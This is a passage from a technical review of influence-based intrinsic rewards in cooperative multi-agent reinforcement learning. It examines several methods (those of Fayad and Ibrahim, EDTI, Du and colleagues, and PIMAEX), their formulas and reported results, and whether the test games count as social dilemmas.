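That interpretation is doubtful, because the gap measures how accurate an estimate is, not how high it is. With a discount of 0.99, a teammate that earns 1 at every step has a discounted future reward of 100, and a correct critic has a gap of $100-(1+0.99\times100)=0$. A teammate that never earns anything also has a gap of zero if its critic predicts zero. Unlike the original influence reward, the formula includes the teammates' rewards, but a small gap can mean that those rewards are predictably low or predictably high.

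The method beat six other algorithms on four battle maps from the video game StarCraft, where a team shares its reward. Fayad and Ibrahim also compared it with the original influence reward in two games that rarely give rewards. In Push-Box, where two agents must push a heavy box in the same direction at the same time, the new method scored 147 and the influence reward scored 87. In Secret Room, where the agents must open doors with switches and meet in the right room, the new method succeeded in 68% of attempts, compared with 25% for the influence reward.

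The new method also included a bonus for trying unfamiliar combinations of actions, which is especially useful when rewards are rare, so its advantage over the influence reward may come partly from better exploration. On one StarCraft map, removing the influence part lowered performance more than removing the bonus, but Fayad and Ibrahim don't report this test for Push-Box or Secret Room.

Their comparison also included EDTI, a method from another team that rewards an agent for its effect on a teammate's expected reward. EDTI beat the original influence reward in both games, with 136 in Push-Box and 34% in Secret Room. This is some evidence that it helps to measure whether influence benefits the other agent.

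None of these games is a social dilemma. The closest is a deception game in which two agents try to reach a target landmark while misleading an adversary about which landmark it is, but the two agents share a goal and conflict only with the adversary. The new method also showed no advantage in this game. Its agents reached the landmark in 95.2% of episodes and their adversary did in 45.1%, a lead of 50 percentage points, while MADDPG agents led the same kind of adversary by 55 points.

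### Influential situations

An agent far away from its teammates has little influence whatever it does, while one standing next to them has a lot. Du, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents should learn to seek out influential situations. They reward agent $i$ with

$$r_t+\alpha\sum_{j\neq i} I\big(S_{t+1}^j;A_t^i\mid S_t^i=s_t^i\big),$$

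where $r_t$ is the team's reward and $S_{t+1}^j$ is agent $j$'s next state, such as its position. Influence thus includes physical effects on a teammate as well as changes in its decisions.

Du and colleagues replace the reward Jaques and colleagues used, the divergence of the chosen action, with the mutual information, which is the same for every action in a given situation. They also compute it as if the agent chose all its actions with equal probability. In the worked example with moving and staying, the influencer would receive a reward of 0.28 for either action, even if it always moved. The agent learns where it can have influence, and it can develop fixed habits without losing this reward.

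The agents can't calculate the mutual information exactly because their movements are continuous, so one network learns to predict the teammate's next state and another estimates the mutual information from those predictions. The agents did significantly worse when the researchers replaced the assumption of equal probabilities with actions stored from earlier play, which came from a mixture of old policies.

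Du and colleagues describe the situations that their reward favours as good for collaboration, but their example is ambiguous. They explain that one robot has strong influence over another when it is nearby and in line with the other's direction of movement. A robot in that position could help the other or cause a crash.

In the experiments, teams of three to five agents chased prey, covered landmarks or spread out along a line. The new reward did better than the original influence reward in every task, though only slightly with four predators. It also generally beat PMIC, which increases the mutual information associated with good team results and reduces it for bad ones, but the two were about equal when three agents had to form a line. All the agents shared one reward, so these results concern only coordination. The new reward worked best with a weight of 0.01, out of five values from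 0 to 0.5.

### Influence multiplied by the other agent's reward

The reward that most directly fills the gap in the original formula comes from Kölle and colleagues, whose PIMAEX method adds the influencee's own reward to the calculation. Agents send messages as in the second of the original experiments, and agent $j$ receives

$$r_j=\sum_{k\neq j}\Big[\alpha\,PI_{j\to k}+\beta\,PI_{j\to k}\,r_k+\gamma\,VI_{j\to k}\Big].$$

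$PI$ is the influence of $j$'s message on $k$'s policy, so the $\alpha$ term is essentially the original influence reward. The $\beta$ term multiplies this influence by $k$'s reward. The $\gamma$ term uses value influence, $VI$, which is $k$'s expected reward after receiving the message minus its average expected reward with other messages. Agent $k$'s reward here includes a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so a sender can earn reward by leading others to them.

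Value influence comes closest of the three terms to measuring benefit. Suppose a message leads a listener to give up an option worth 3 for one worth 1. Value influence is negative, because the listener is worse off than it would have been without the message. The $\beta$ term with the KL divergence is still positive, because the listener earned something and the message influenced it. With pointwise mutual information, the $\beta$ term can be negative, but only when the message made the listener's chosen action less likely. If the listener still does well in that case, the sender loses reward.

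Kölle and colleagues also average over the messages the sender did not send, weighted equally, which removes the original penalty on common signals. In the earlier example, moving would be compared only with staying, and the influencer would earn a reward of 1.15 for moving, however often it moved.

They tested the terms one at a time in a game called Consume/Explore. Each of four agents has a private supply of items and earns a reward of 1 for each item it consumes. At any step it can explore instead, which earns nothing immediately. After 2,000 successful explorations, everyone's supply increases. An exploration is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at the same step.

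All three versions of PIMAEX collected more than agents with only a curiosity bonus. Those agents in turn collected more than plain PPO agents, which got worse during training. The $\beta$ version had the highest total and the most consistent results, while the $\alpha$ version explored the most. The $\alpha$ result is encouraging for the original reward, but none of the agents without an influence reward could send messages, so the gain may come partly from the communication channel. Each result also rests on only three seeds.

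Kölle and colleagues call Consume/Explore a sequential social dilemma, which would make theirs the only later influence reward tested in one. But with the settings they used, the conflict of interest is slight. Each agent starts out receiving one new item every ten steps, and this can never rise above five. It therefore needs at most half its steps to consume everything it has, and it can explore during the rest without consuming any less. A failed exploration carries no penalty. The inequalities that define a social dilemma require some temptation to defect, and here an agent that refuses to explore gains almost nothing. The game is hard mainly because the benefits of exploring arrive late.

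Cleanup would be a better test of value influence, because agents there give up apples to clean. Harvest would be harder for value influence, because a sender would earn a reward even for leading a listener to the last apple in a patch.
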